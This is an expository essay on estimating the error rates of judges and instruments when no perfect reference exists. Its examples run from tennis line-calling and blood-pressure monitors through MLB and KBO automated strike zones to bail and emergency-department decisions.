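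The law firm Burges Salmon describes another failure at the same tournament, in which the system announced a "fault" in the middle of a rally. According to guidance from the LTA, British tennis's governing body, operators can cause such problems by selecting the wrong service box or failing to start tracking before a serve. The guidance says that, apart from these errors, the live system makes no incorrect calls because it announces every ball it measures as out, but that is true only if "out" is defined as whatever the system measures as out.

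The ITF tests for breakdowns separately from accuracy. A Gold system that makes live calls may miss or get wrong at most one call in 12 hours of play, and auditors count a call as wrong only when the mistake is clear. The system must also average at least 80 hours between breakdowns. During tournaments, officials give a system 20 penalty points if it goes down for up to 15 minutes and 50 if a fault gives the point to the wrong player. A system used for 64 matches is allowed up to 128 penalty points. The average error in millimetres therefore doesn't show how often a system will be unavailable.

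The log also has to record outages, so that researchers can distinguish "in" from "no measurement". A live system announces only balls that are out, so players take silence to mean "in". If a researcher did the same with a log that didn't record outages, Kartal's shot would count as in, and an umpire who correctly called it out would seem to have made a mistake.

### Comparing two instruments when neither is perfect

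In tennis, high-speed video can test the accuracy of the automated line-calling system. Many fields have no comparable check, so statisticians have developed ways to estimate the error rates of two or more judges without assuming that any of them is perfect.

The usual method for measurements on a scale comes from Bland and Altman's *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement* (1986). Researchers measure the same people or objects with both instruments and subtract one reading from the other each time. They then calculate the average difference and the range that should contain about 95 per cent of the differences, roughly two standard deviations either side of the average. The ends of this range are called the *limits of agreement*.

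Bland and Altman compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings from 17 people had a correlation of 0.94, and on average the meters differed by only about 2 litres a minute. But the limits of agreement ran from about 80 litres a minute below to 76 above, enough to matter to a doctor. The correlation was high mainly because some people can breathe out much faster than others, and both meters detected this difference.

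The limits of agreement between two instruments do not show which one is wrong. If two camera systems each had random errors with a standard deviation of 4.5 millimetres, their readings of the same bounce would typically differ by up to about 12.5 millimetres. A perfect system paired with one whose errors had a standard deviation of 6.4 millimetres would produce the same limits. Repeating each measurement can show how much each instrument varies, but comparing their readings will not reveal an error that has the same size and direction in both.

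### Working out three judges' error rates from their disagreements

With yes-or-no decisions, a third judge makes it possible to estimate everyone's error rate from the disagreements alone. Suppose three judges call the same balls, and let *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ be their error rates. Assume that each judge is equally likely to misjudge a ball that landed in and one that landed out, and that one judge's mistakes tell us nothing about another's. The formula for an official and an instrument then gives the disagreement rate for judges 1 and 2:

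d₁₂ = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

Doubling this and subtracting it from 1 gives a neater equation:

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

The other two pairs have equations of the same form. If we multiply the equations for the two pairs that include judge 1, then divide by the equation for judges 2 and 3, everything about the other two judges cancels out:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 disagree on 14 per cent of balls, judges 1 and 3 on 22 per cent, and judges 2 and 3 on 18.5 per cent. The right-hand side is 0.72 × 0.56 / 0.63, which is 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so judge 1's error rate is 10 per cent. We take the positive root because we assume the judges do better than chance. The other equations give 5 per cent for judge 2 and 15 per cent for judge 3, so we can calculate all three error rates without knowing where any of the balls landed.

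Real judges often make one kind of mistake more than the other. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to allow for this with only two judges, provided that both examine two groups of cases. With one group, there are five unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people who have the disease. The results supply only three independent numbers, because the shares of the four combinations of positive and negative must add up to 100 per cent. A second group supplies three more numbers but adds only one unknown, its own share of people with the disease, so there are six numbers for six unknowns.

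Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from one group and 1,322 from another. They estimated that about 3 per cent of the first group and 72 per cent of the second were infected. Each test missed a little over 3 per cent of infections. One test wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of uninfected people, and the other 1.6 per cent. The method needs the two groups to have different rates of disease and assumes that each test has the same error rates in both. That assumption would fail in tennis if one group of matches had more close calls.

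Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with larger panels and more than two possible answers. In their example, anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic on a four-point scale. The method starts with a rough guess at each patient's correct rating, based on the panel's votes. It uses those guesses to estimate how often each doctor confuses one rating with another, then re-estimates the correct ratings, giving more weight to doctors who seem more accurate. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

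### When judges make the same mistakes

All these estimates for yes-or-no decisions depend on the judges making their mistakes independently. The three judges in the earlier example have true error rates of 10, 5 and 15 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, judges 1 and 2 would both be wrong on 0.5 per cent of balls. If they are both wrong on 3 per cent instead, perhaps because they stand in similar places and misjudge the same shots, their disagreement rate falls from 14 to 9 per cent. The other two disagreement rates stay the same, but all three error-rate estimates change.

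| | True error rate | Estimate with shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 10% | 7.3% |
| Judge 2 | 5% | 2.0% |
| Judge 3 | 15% | 17.2% |

The method treats agreement between judges 1 and 2 as a sign of accuracy, so it underestimates their error rates and overestimates the independent judge's. We can't detect this from the three disagreement rates, because the formula still produces plausible answers. The same thing can happen when two people check an AI system's output against the same faulty answer key.

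Differences in difficulty between cases can lead judges to make the same mistakes even if they don't influence each other. Suppose half the balls are easy and half are hard, and each of three judges never misjudges an easy ball but misjudges 20 per cent of hard ones. Each judge's true error rate is 10 per cent. Each pair disagrees on 32 per cent of the hard balls, or 16 per cent of all balls, and the formula gives an error rate of 8.8 per cent. Applying it to the hard balls alone gives the correct 20 per cent. Grouping cases by difficulty helps, but it cannot reveal a mistake that every judge makes on the same ball. If a skidding ball is in but looks out to all three judges, they will agree, and the method will count them all as right.

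Choosing judges that err for different reasons can help more than using a better formula. A camera system and a line judge are likely to do so, while two line judges may see the same illusion. Checking even a small random sample of calls against high-speed video would also show whether the judges were making the same mistakes.

### Blood-pressure monitors and the people who validate them

Human judges sometimes have to serve as the reference standard for a medical instrument meant to improve on them. The traditional way to take blood pressure is to inflate a cuff around the arm, let the air out slowly and listen through a stethoscope for the sounds of blood flowing. People doing this may mishear the sounds, let the air out too fast or round the reading to the nearest 10. An automatic monitor avoids these problems, but someone first has to establish that it is accurate.

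The usual way to test an automated blood pressure monitor is to compare it with trained people using a stethoscope. Stergiou and colleagues (2018), in *A Universal Standard for the Validation of Blood Pressure Measuring Devices*, call for at least 85 participants and two observers who listen at the same time without seeing each other's readings. If the observers differ by more than 4 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the researchers discard that pair of readings. The monitor passes the main test if its average difference from the observers is no more than 5 mmHg and the standard deviation of the differences is no more than 8 mmHg.

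Averaging two observers' readings leaves little random error. Suppose the observers' readings differ from each other with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg, and their errors are independent. The average of their two readings has a random error with a standard deviation of about 1.5 mmHg. If the monitor's differences from that average have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the monitor's own error has a standard deviation of about 7.9 mmHg. As with Hawk-Eye and the officials, a small random error in the reference standard barely affects the result.

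Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. If the observers learned the same technique and both read 3 mmHg too low, they would agree with each other, and a perfect monitor would seem to read 3 mmHg too high. It would still pass, but a manufacturer who adjusted it to match the observers more closely would build their error into the machine. A hospital that later used the monitor to check its nurses would wrongly conclude that nurses trained in the same technique were accurate.

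## The view that the human and the instrument apply different rules

An accurate instrument and an accurate judge will still disagree if they apply different rules. This problem rarely arises in tennis, where line judges and electronic systems use the same painted line. In baseball, the rulebook describes one strike zone, the automated ball-strike system (ABS) enforces another, and umpires have traditionally called a third. Some of the umpires' apparent mistakes are therefore due to differences between these definitions.

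Wang and colleagues base this argument on a study of how MLB designed ABS, for which they watched games and interviewed seven league executives and eleven fans. The rulebook's strike zone is a solid block that depends on the batter's stance, but ABS uses a flat rectangle based on the batter's standing height.

Suppose a curveball is falling at a 10-degree angle when it reaches a six-foot batter, and the bottom of the zone is 19.4 inches off the ground. The top of the ball is at 20 inches when it crosses the front of the plate, so the ball clips the rulebook zone. By the middle of the plate, 8.5 inches farther back, the ball has dropped 1.5 inches and passes under the ABS rectangle. An umpire who followed the rulebook perfectly would call a strike, and ABS would reverse the call.

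### How MLB arrived at its zone

MLB tried several versions of the automated zone before it settled on the current one. Wang and colleagues assembled the sequence below, mostly from press reports. When reports gave different dates, they used the earliest.

| Setting | Versions tried |
|---|---|
| Width | 17 inches (2019), 19 inches (2020), 17 inches (2023) |
| Top | Based on height (2019), 56% of height (2021), 51% (2022), based on stance (2023), 53.5% (2024) |
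| Bottom | Based on height (2019), 28% of height (2021), 27% (2022), based on stance (2023), 27% (2024) |
| Shape | Solid (2019), flat, with two positions tested (2021), flat at the middle of the plate (2023) |

For a six-foot batter, the top of the strike zone has ranged from 36.7 to 40.3 inches above the ground, a difference greater than the width of a baseball.

The first trials showed why MLB might not want to enforce the rulebook exactly. Baseball America's *Imperfections And All, Robo Umps Make Significant Impact* reports that in the Atlantic League, an independent league that MLB used for testing, the textbook strike zone produced high strikes that were almost impossible to hit. The league lowered the zone by a few inches.

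In 2023, MLB tried basing the strike zone on the batter's stance. It set the bottom of the zone at the bend of the back knee and the top 8 inches above the midpoint of the hips. MLB dropped this method because the data were not reliable enough, partly because the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, where the top of the rulebook zone lies. A batter's standing height is much easier to measure and does not change between pitches.

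MLB chose the percentages based on how it wanted games to look. An executive told Wang and colleagues that the league had hoped to reduce both strikeouts and walks, so that batters would hit the ball more often. But a smaller zone reduced strikeouts and increased walks. The final setting produced a zone slightly smaller than the one umpires were calling, and it slightly reduced strikeouts in testing. PBS's *5 things to know about robot umpires coming to MLB* reports that the league also raised the top of the zone from 51 to 53.5 per cent after pitchers complained.

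Umpires influenced where MLB placed the automated zone over the plate. Players in the 2019 trials disliked the solid zone, particularly when it called low curveballs strikes. Umpires usually called those pitches balls, even though they were strikes under the rulebook. MLB switched to a flat zone, asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes, and moved the rectangle back from the front of the plate until it matched their answers better. At the top of the zone, however, the move adds strikes, because a curveball can pass above the rectangle's old position and drop into the new one.

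MLB therefore partly fitted its current standard for grading umpires to the way umpires already called pitches. If it had kept the solid zone, it would have counted many of their calls on low curveballs as mistakes. Changing the shape removed those mistakes without making any umpire more accurate. The fit is only partial because MLB chose the height limits for other reasons.

By July 2024, Commissioner Rob Manfred was describing the tracking as accurate to a hundredth of an inch, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robot umpire challenge system could be tested next spring training* (2024) reported little desire to enforce the rulebook's definition. League officials later gave a median error of 0.17 inches, larger than Manfred's figure.

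### How much the definition matters in Korea

In 2024, the Korea Baseball Organization (KBO), South Korea's top professional league, went further than MLB by giving every ball-strike decision to an automated system. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (Cho and Lee, 2026) compared the system's calls with those of the human umpires it replaced, using about 1.2 million pitches from 2021 to 2026, including 657,000 on which the batter did not swing.

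Cho and Lee first had to work out exactly what the machine counted as a strike. The league publishes the zone's dimensions, including an extra 2 centimetres on each side of the plate, but does not say whether the whole ball must be inside. They tested 16 possible definitions against the machine's calls. The table shows five of them.

| How much of the ball must be in the zone | Width of the zone | Where the system checks the pitch | Agreement with the machine |
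|---|---|---|---|
| Any part | Plate plus 2 cm each side | Middle of the plate | 98.6% |
| Any part | Plate only | Middle of the plate | 96.6% |
| Any part | Plate plus 2 cm each side | Front of the plate | 95.7% |
| The whole ball | Plate plus 2 cm each side | Middle of the plate | 93.0% |
| The whole ball | Plate only | Middle and back of the plate | 89.2% |

Even the best definition did not match every call, partly because the league's registered heights differ slightly from those the machine uses. Using the machine's heights raised agreement to 99.1 per cent.

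Cho and Lee then applied the best definition to the last two seasons with human umpires. The umpires agreed with it on 91.4 per cent of pitches in 2022 and 91.6 per cent in 2023, so they disagreed on about 8.5 per cent. The "any part" and "whole ball" definitions, otherwise identical, must differ on at least 5.6 per cent of pitches. A researcher who guessed wrong about this detail could change the umpires' apparent error rate by several percentage points.

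The 8.5 per cent is also a disagreement rate, not an error rate, because the machine's zone did not exist until 2024. In 2022 the league told umpires to call a wider zone. Their agreement with the later machine zone rose from 89.8 per cent in 2021 to 91.4 per cent in 2022, and the share of pitches inside that zone that they called balls fell from 18.6 to 13.7 per cent. At least some of this apparent improvement probably came from the new instructions rather than from umpires seeing pitches more accurately.

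### Which disagreements come from a different rule

Low curveballs are a good example of a different rule, because umpires, players and the league all knew that umpires did not call them strikes. Many of the differences in Korea are harder to defend as cases of a different rule.

Human umpires there barely adjusted the top of the zone to the batter's height. They placed it about 102 centimetres off the ground for the shortest batters and 105 for the tallest, while the machine placed it at 110 for the tallest. MLB's rulebook also ties the zone to the batter's body, so a nearly fixed zone would depart from that definition as well as from the machine's.

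The umpires' calls also depended on how the catcher received the pitch. Catchers can make a pitch look more like a strike, a skill known as *framing*. Cho and Lee estimated how much each catcher changed the chance of a strike on pitches in the same location, with separate estimates for alternate halves of each season's games. Under human umpires, the two sets of estimates had correlations of 0.60 to 0.81, so some catchers were consistently better at framing than others. Under the machine, the estimates from one half did not reliably predict those from the other.

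Framing works by changing what the umpire believes about the pitch, though baseball fans may value it as an art, as Wang and colleagues point out. After seeing a replay, an umpire might defend calling a low curveball a ball because everybody expects that call, but could hardly defend calling a pitch a strike because of how the catcher held the glove. The argument about different rules therefore applies to shared conventions, but not to every consistent pattern in the calls.

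### The margin MLB used to grade umpires

MLB also graded its umpires by a separate standard. For about two decades it gave them 2 inches of leeway around the edge of the zone, and a labour agreement in December 2024 reduced this to three-quarters of an inch.

Sources disagree about where the old leeway applied. CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires* (2025) repeated a report in The Athletic that the leeway extended 2 inches both inside and outside the zone. According to an editor's note on FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* (2025), The Athletic later corrected this to say that the old leeway applied only outside the zone, while the new leeway applies on both sides of the edge. An earlier Referee article by Ronan describes the grading zone as at least 21 inches wide, the width of the plate plus 2 inches on each side. That fits the correction but does not rule out leeway inside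 the zone.

The correction matters because it changes which calls the new system punishes.

| Pitch and call | Grade before 2025 | Grade from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike call on a pitch 1 inch outside | Correct | Wrong |
| Strike call on a pitch ½ inch outside | Correct | Correct |
| Ball call on a pitch ½ inch inside | Wrong | Correct |
| Ball call on a pitch 1 inch inside | Wrong | Wrong |

Before 2025, umpires could safely make either call in a band that ran from the edge of the zone to 2 inches outside it. The new band is 1.5 inches wide and centred on the edge, so it shrank by only a quarter, but its centre moved an inch inwards. As a reader commented under FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, an unsure umpire used to do better by calling a strike but now does better by calling a ball.

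Umpires did call more balls early in the 2025 season. Of the pitches within one ball's width of the edge that batters did not swing at, umpires called 42.7 per cent strikes, the lowest share on record, even though 44.9 per cent were in the zone, the highest share in ten years. Pitchers and catchers complained that the zone had shrunk. MLB replied that the rulebook zone was the same and that it had not told umpires to call a different one, in a statement quoted in Bleacher Report's *MLB Says Umpire Strike Zone 'Has Not Changed'*. Both sides could be right, since the league had changed how it graded umpires and umpires had changed their calls.

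Over the whole season, umpires' overall accuracy rose from 92.53 to 92.83 per cent, a record, but their accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points. About 68 per cent of the pitches they judged were outside the zone. If the mix of pitches was similar in both years, their accuracy on pitches outside the zone must have risen by about 1.2 points.

The new margin is probably not the only cause. FanGraphs found that accuracy inside the zone had also fallen in each of the three previous seasons. Most of the pitches umpires judge are outside the zone, so calling more balls can improve their overall accuracy even without a change in grading. However, the 2025 drop was by far the largest of the four and came in the year MLB stopped counting ball calls just inside the edge as errors.

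### What published accuracy figures count

FanGraphs compares umpires' calls with the strike zone from Statcast, MLB's tracking system, and counts even the narrowest miss as an error. It does not apply the margin the league allows when it grades umpires. By this measure, umpires got 84.1 per cent of calls right in 2008 and 92.8 per cent in 2023. FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 1* reports a slight fall in 2024, the first since pitch tracking began. The 2025 rate works out to 10.9 mistakes a game.

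Other published figures use different rules. UmpScorecards, a website that grades every MLB umpire, put accuracy at roughly 94 per cent, according to PBS. UmpScorecards' *Accuracy and Expected Stats* explains that, until 2026, the site simulated 500 possible locations for each pitch, based on the likely tracking error. It counted a call as wrong only if more than 90 per cent of those locations contradicted it. If tracking errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of a quarter of an inch, a ball has to miss the strike zone by about a third of an inch before a strike call counts as wrong.

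UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) gives a second reason for this leeway. Nobody could say exactly where the strike zone was, so the site penalised umpires only for near-certain errors. Its tolerance covered uncertainty about both the ball's location and the rule.

UmpScorecards dropped the tolerance in 2026, when it adopted the ABS zone. In a test on about 1,600 challenged pitches from spring training, its calculations matched ABS more than 99.5 per cent of the time. The site estimated that removing the tolerance would add about 1.5 mistakes per 100 pitches, which is close to the gap between its old figure and FanGraphs'. Grading against the ABS zone would add roughly another half a mistake. The same calls that were 94 per cent accurate on the old scale would therefore be about 92 per cent accurate on the new one.

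The Statcast figures are also ambiguous. Baseball Savant (2026) says that its zone followed the batter's stance until 2025, while FanGraphs says that Statcast did not account for stance. For the opening weeks of 2025, CBS Sports reported an accuracy of just over 88 per cent, while FanGraphs found 92.6 per cent. CBS Sports did not explain which pitches it had counted.

The share of close calls affects these figures too, as it does in tennis. In 2025, minor-league umpires had a higher overall score than major-league umpires but did slightly worse on both close and easy pitches.

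| | Close pitches, within one ball's width of the edge | All other pitches | Overall | Share of pitches that were close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major leagues | 82.2% | 99.73% | 92.8% | 39.5% |
| Minor leagues | 81.6% | 99.71% | 93.1% | 36.4% |

Minor-league pitchers hit the edge of the zone less often, so their umpires had more easy calls. The minor-league figures also overstate the accuracy of the initial calls because they include corrections from challenges.

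### When a new zone becomes the rule

UmpScorecards considered the argument that ABS and umpires use different zones and decided that it no longer mattered. It describes the introduction of challenges as "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". If ABS can overturn an umpire's call, the umpire should try to call the ABS zone, whatever the league's reasons for choosing it. The 53.5 per cent limit may be arbitrary, but so is the width of a tennis court, and line judges are still expected to apply it.

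Players can challenge any call while their team has challenges left, and the umpire cannot know in advance which calls they will accept, so the only way to be consistent is to apply one zone to every pitch. One could say that the old, human zone still governs most of the game, because the umpire's decision stands unless challenged and players challenge few calls (about 1 per cent of all pitches in a 2024 trial in Triple-A, the highest level of the minor leagues). However, UmpScorecards reports early signs that umpires are adjusting to the new zone.

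This reply applies only from the date of the change. In 2018, an umpire who called a low curveball a ball was following a convention that MLB later built into ABS, while one who called it a strike was following the rulebook. Baseball Savant now displays each pitch with the zone in use at the time of the game, which is also the right way to score individual calls. To compare umpires across the change, a researcher needs to score both periods against the same zone and accept that umpires in one period were not trying to call that zone.

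UmpScorecards' estimate suggests that the change of zone accounts for only a small part of the disagreement in MLB. Umpires would be wrong on about 8 pitches in 100 against the ABS zone, and only about half a pitch fewer against the flat zone the site used before. That difference is a net figure, so some calls may have changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The comparison also doesn't cover the rulebook's three-dimensional zone. Still, most of the calls that ABS would count as mistakes would also have been mistakes under the flat zone.

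Wang and colleagues go further than UmpScorecards and argue that the enforcement technology itself "constitutes what the rule is". They compare it to the umpire in an old joke who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them. Taken literally, this would mean that ABS cannot be wrong, and that umpires could not be wrong before it. MLB did not treat its umpires that way, since it graded them for more than two decades. The rule MLB adopted in 2026 defines the strike zone as a rectangle with a set size and position, and Hawk-Eye only estimates whether the ball touched it. If Hawk-Eye puts a pitch a tenth of an inch outside the zone, the pitch counts as a ball, but it may have been a strike under MLB's definition.

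## The view that error depends on outcomes, costs and what the judge knew

However MLB defines its strike zone, every pitch either touches the zone or misses it. A bail judge has no such fact, because nobody can measure on the day of the decision whether a defendant would come back to court. Researchers compare the judge with a statistical prediction, such as a 30 per cent chance of missing court, which is compatible with either releasing or detaining the defendant.

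Outcomes alone don't show whether a judge made a mistake. If a judge releases 100 defendants who each have a 10 per cent chance of missing court, about 10 will miss it. Counting those releases as mistakes would give an error rate of about 10 per cent to a judge who had estimated every risk correctly, and a judge could reduce the rate to zero by jailing everybody.

On this view, a decision is an error only if the judge should have decided differently, given what the judge could know and how much harm each kind of mistake does. This makes individual errors very hard to identify, but economists have found ways to show that a large set of decisions must contain some.

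### How costs set the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a defendant would miss court after being let go. Detaining somebody who would have come back does harm *C*. Detaining somebody who would have stayed away brings a benefit *B*. The expected gain from detention, compared with release, is:

pB − (1 − p)C

The judge should detain when this is positive, which happens when:

p > C / (C + B)

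The right-hand side is the judge's threshold. It depends only on how bad the judge considers a needless detention relative to a missed court date, so two careful judges can disagree without either making an error. Judge Reyes thinks a needless detention is three times as bad, which gives a threshold of 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. Judge Cole thinks the two are equally bad, which gives 50 per cent. If both correctly estimate a defendant's risk at 60 per cent, Reyes will release and Cole will detain. A researcher who scored them against a cut-off of 50 per cent would count as an error every release Reyes made at a risk between 50 and 75 per cent.

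The same formula applies to a doctor deciding whether to test a patient for a heart attack. If missing a heart attack is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. Among patients at that threshold, 19 tests in 20 find no heart attack, and the doctor is right to order them all.

Judges also learn things that never reach the file. A model that has only the criminal record may put a defendant's risk at 60 per cent, while Judge Cole, who has just heard the defendant's employer promise to drive him to court, puts it at 40 and releases him. Economists call such knowledge *private information*. It can improve a decision, but a judge may feel just as well informed when relying on something irrelevant, such as a defendant's manner, and the record of the decision looks the same in both cases.

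We can also infer from a judge's decisions how the judge weighs needless detentions against missed court dates. If a judge with no private information releases defendants who have a 60 per cent chance of missing court and detains those with a 70 per cent chance, the judge's threshold for detention must lie between the two. The judge is therefore treating a needless detention as 1.5 to 2.3 times as bad as a missed court date. If the judge instead detains at 60 per cent and releases at 70, no threshold fits the decisions. Most of the methods below look for reversals of this kind, while allowing for private information.

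### Outcomes that the decision hides

Bail decisions also hide some outcomes, because no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released. In 2017, the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the *selective labels* problem. In a challenge system, by contrast, a player's objection determines which calls get checked.

In the example below, 100 defendants have identical records. Half have a relative in the courtroom, which the judge can see but the file does not record.

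| | Defendants | Judge's decision | Would miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative present | 50 | Release | 5 (10%) |
| No relative present | 50 | Detain | 20 (40%), never observed |

Of the 50 defendants the judge jailed, 20 would have missed court and 30 would have appeared. A researcher with only the files sees that 10 per cent of the released defendants missed court and that the detained defendants have the same records. If the researcher assumes the same rate for both groups, the judge appears to have jailed 45 people needlessly to prevent five missed court dates. A model trained on the released defendants would make the same error, estimating everyone's risk at 10 per cent when the average is 25.

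### Using lenient judges to see what strict judges hide

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, get round part of this problem by comparing judges. Bail judges in New York City work shifts set by a rotating calendar, and lawyers have little say in which judge hears a case. Judges in the same courtroom at similar times should therefore see similar defendants, even though some release many more of them than others. The comparison has four steps:

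1. Group the judges by the share of defendants they release, comparing only judges who worked in the same courts at similar times.
2. Train a model on other cases to predict who will miss court, and apply it to the defendants whom the most lenient judges released.
3. Detain the riskiest of these defendants on paper, one at a time, until the release rate has fallen to that of a stricter group of judges.
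4. Count how many of the remaining defendants missed court, and compare this with the number among those whom the stricter judges released.

Invented numbers show how this works.

| | Released, out of 100 | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judges | 80 | 14 |
| Model, starting from the lenient judges' releases | 80 | 12 |

The strict judges detained ten more people than the lenient judges and prevented four missed court dates. The model also detained ten more and prevented six. The researchers don't have to guess what those ten people would have done, because the lenient judges released them. With the release rate held at 80, the strict judges also can't do worse in the comparison just because they weigh the costs differently from the model's designers.

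The method can test the effect of detaining people whom lenient judges released, but not of releasing people whom they detained. It also assumes that lenient and strict judges have equally good private information. If the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting a hidden risk, they would already have removed the most dangerous defendants from the pool, and the model's results would look better because of their insight. Judges may well differ in this way, as radiologists differ in how well they read the same kind of scan.

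Kleinberg and colleagues worked with 758,027 New York cases from 2008 to 2013. In one simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk reduced failures to appear in court, which they call "crime", by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing failures to appear. These figures depend on more assumptions than the four-step comparison because the simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate what those people would have done from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records.

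They concluded that both strict and lenient judges misused the information in defendants' files. But they pooled the judges, so we cannot tell from the result which judges made mistakes, or how many did.

### A test that allows for any costs and any private information

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tests each judge separately and by a much more lenient standard. A judge fails only if no combination of costs and private information could justify the pattern of decisions. The costs may differ between judges and may vary with some of the defendant's characteristics, such as race and age. Allowing them to vary with race keeps the researcher from mistaking prejudice for a poor estimate of risk, and does not imply approval of discrimination.

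The reasoning assumes that a judge should have a single risk threshold for defendants of the same race and age. If the judge estimates risks correctly, taking into account whatever the judge noticed in court, everyone released is below the threshold and everyone detained is above it. The same must hold for average risks, so however we divide these defendants by their records, the people released from one group should not miss court more often than the people detained from another group would have if released.

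Nobody knows how often the detained defendants would have missed court, but lenient judges' decisions help set an upper limit. The numbers below are again invented and are for defendants with low-risk records.

- Lenient judges release 95 out of 100, and ten of those miss court. Even if the other five would all have missed it, the total for 100 such defendants is at most 15.
- Judge Shah sees 100 similar defendants and releases 80, of whom seven miss court.
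- At most eight of the 20 people whom Shah detained would therefore have missed court, or 40 per cent.

If half of the defendants with high-risk records whom Shah released missed court, no single threshold fits Shah's decisions. The threshold would have to be at least 50 per cent to justify the releases and at most 40 per cent to justify the detentions. Shah could have done better by detaining more high-risk defendants and fewer low-risk ones. Shah may have noticed warning signs in the 20 low-risk defendants, but the 40 per cent limit already allows for the worst that those signs could have meant.

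Rambachan also proves that the test needs both of its main assumptions to show that a judge made a mistake. If every characteristic can affect a judge's costs, the threshold can differ for each defendant, and any decision can be justified. If researchers put no limit on the missing outcomes, they cannot rule out that the judge had perfect foresight and detained only people who would have fled.

### What the test found in New York

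Rambachan's October 2022 draft uses 569,256 cases heard by 265 judges. It tests the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. A model uses the outcomes of people released by other judges to sort defendants into ten groups by predicted risk.

This model is far less accurate than Hawk-Eye. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who did not, it ranks the first as riskier about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. How often judges disagreed with it would therefore be a useless measure of their errors. Rambachan uses the model only to sort defendants into groups, then relies on what those defendants actually did.

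| Characteristics that may affect a judge's costs | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction matters because a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would fail about one careful judge in 20 by chance. According to the published abstract, at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, which corresponds to five of these 25. This figure is a minimum because the judges who passed may also have made mistakes that the test could not detect. It describes the busiest judges, who may not be typical of the other 240. It is also a share of judges, not of decisions, so we cannot compare it with the 13.9 per cent of close calls that tennis officials got wrong.

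Rambachan found that the judges who failed underreacted to the difference in risk between the safest and riskiest tenths of defendants, wherever the estimates were precise enough to determine a direction. For example, a judge might treat an 80 per cent chance of missing court as 67 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance as 33 per cent. The true odds, 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, differ sixteenfold, but the judge acts on odds of about 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, which differ only fourfold.

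For every judge who failed before the correction, the worst reversal involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest of the ten groups. The worst reversal involved Black defendants for nine of the 12 judges when costs could vary with race and age, and for 13 of 14 when costs could vary with race and the seriousness of the charge.

This pattern affects what a court should do about the mistakes. Rambachan simulated an algorithm that took over only the safest and riskiest cases from the judges who failed. Because some outcomes are unknown, he compared the worst results consistent with the data. However bad a needless detention was assumed to be relative to a missed court date, the algorithm did at least as well as the judges, and up to 20 per cent better. When it took over all of these judges' cases, the results depended on that assumption. If a needless detention was between 0.3 and 0.8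 times as bad as a missed court date, equivalent to a threshold of 23 to 44 per cent, the algorithm did no better and sometimes worse. The judges may have known something useful about the medium-risk cases that was not in the files.

### Testing for heart attacks

In medicine, it is possible to check some of the kinds of decisions that can't be checked in bail courts. If a doctor sends a patient home without a test and the patient then has a heart attack, the hospital's records may show it. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) used such records to study 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015.

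The doctors had to decide whether to test for a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. They could order a stress test, which makes the heart work harder while a monitor records it, or send the patient straight to catheterization, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries and injects dye. Catheterization can cause kidney failure or a stroke. But an untreated blockage can kill, and its symptoms may resemble those of acid reflux.

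Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict which tests would find a blockage. They used the rest to look for groups of patients where the doctors' decisions diverged from the model's predictions. They counted a divergence as a mistake only after checking what happened to the patients.

The tests cost an average of $89,714 per year of life that the resulting treatment could be expected to save. That average would make testing look worthwhile, but it combines patients who were likely to benefit with many who were not, and 62 per cent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life.

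Other patients went untested although the model put them at high risk. Within 30 days, they suffered serious heart problems at rates well above those at which clinical guidelines recommend testing, and a third of these events led to death. Many of these patients did not even receive an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and painless recording of the heart's electrical activity. That is hard to explain if the doctors recognised the danger but considered the patients too frail for invasive treatment.

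Over-testing and under-testing together point to misjudgement. A hospital that earns money from each test gives its doctors a reason to lower their threshold, so they test too many low-risk patients, but they should still test the high-risk ones. A doctor who worries more than most about the dangers of catheterization will raise the threshold and test fewer people at every level of risk. Neither doctor would test low-risk patients while sending high-risk ones home. Doctors with good private information might appear to do this, which is why the patients' later health matters.

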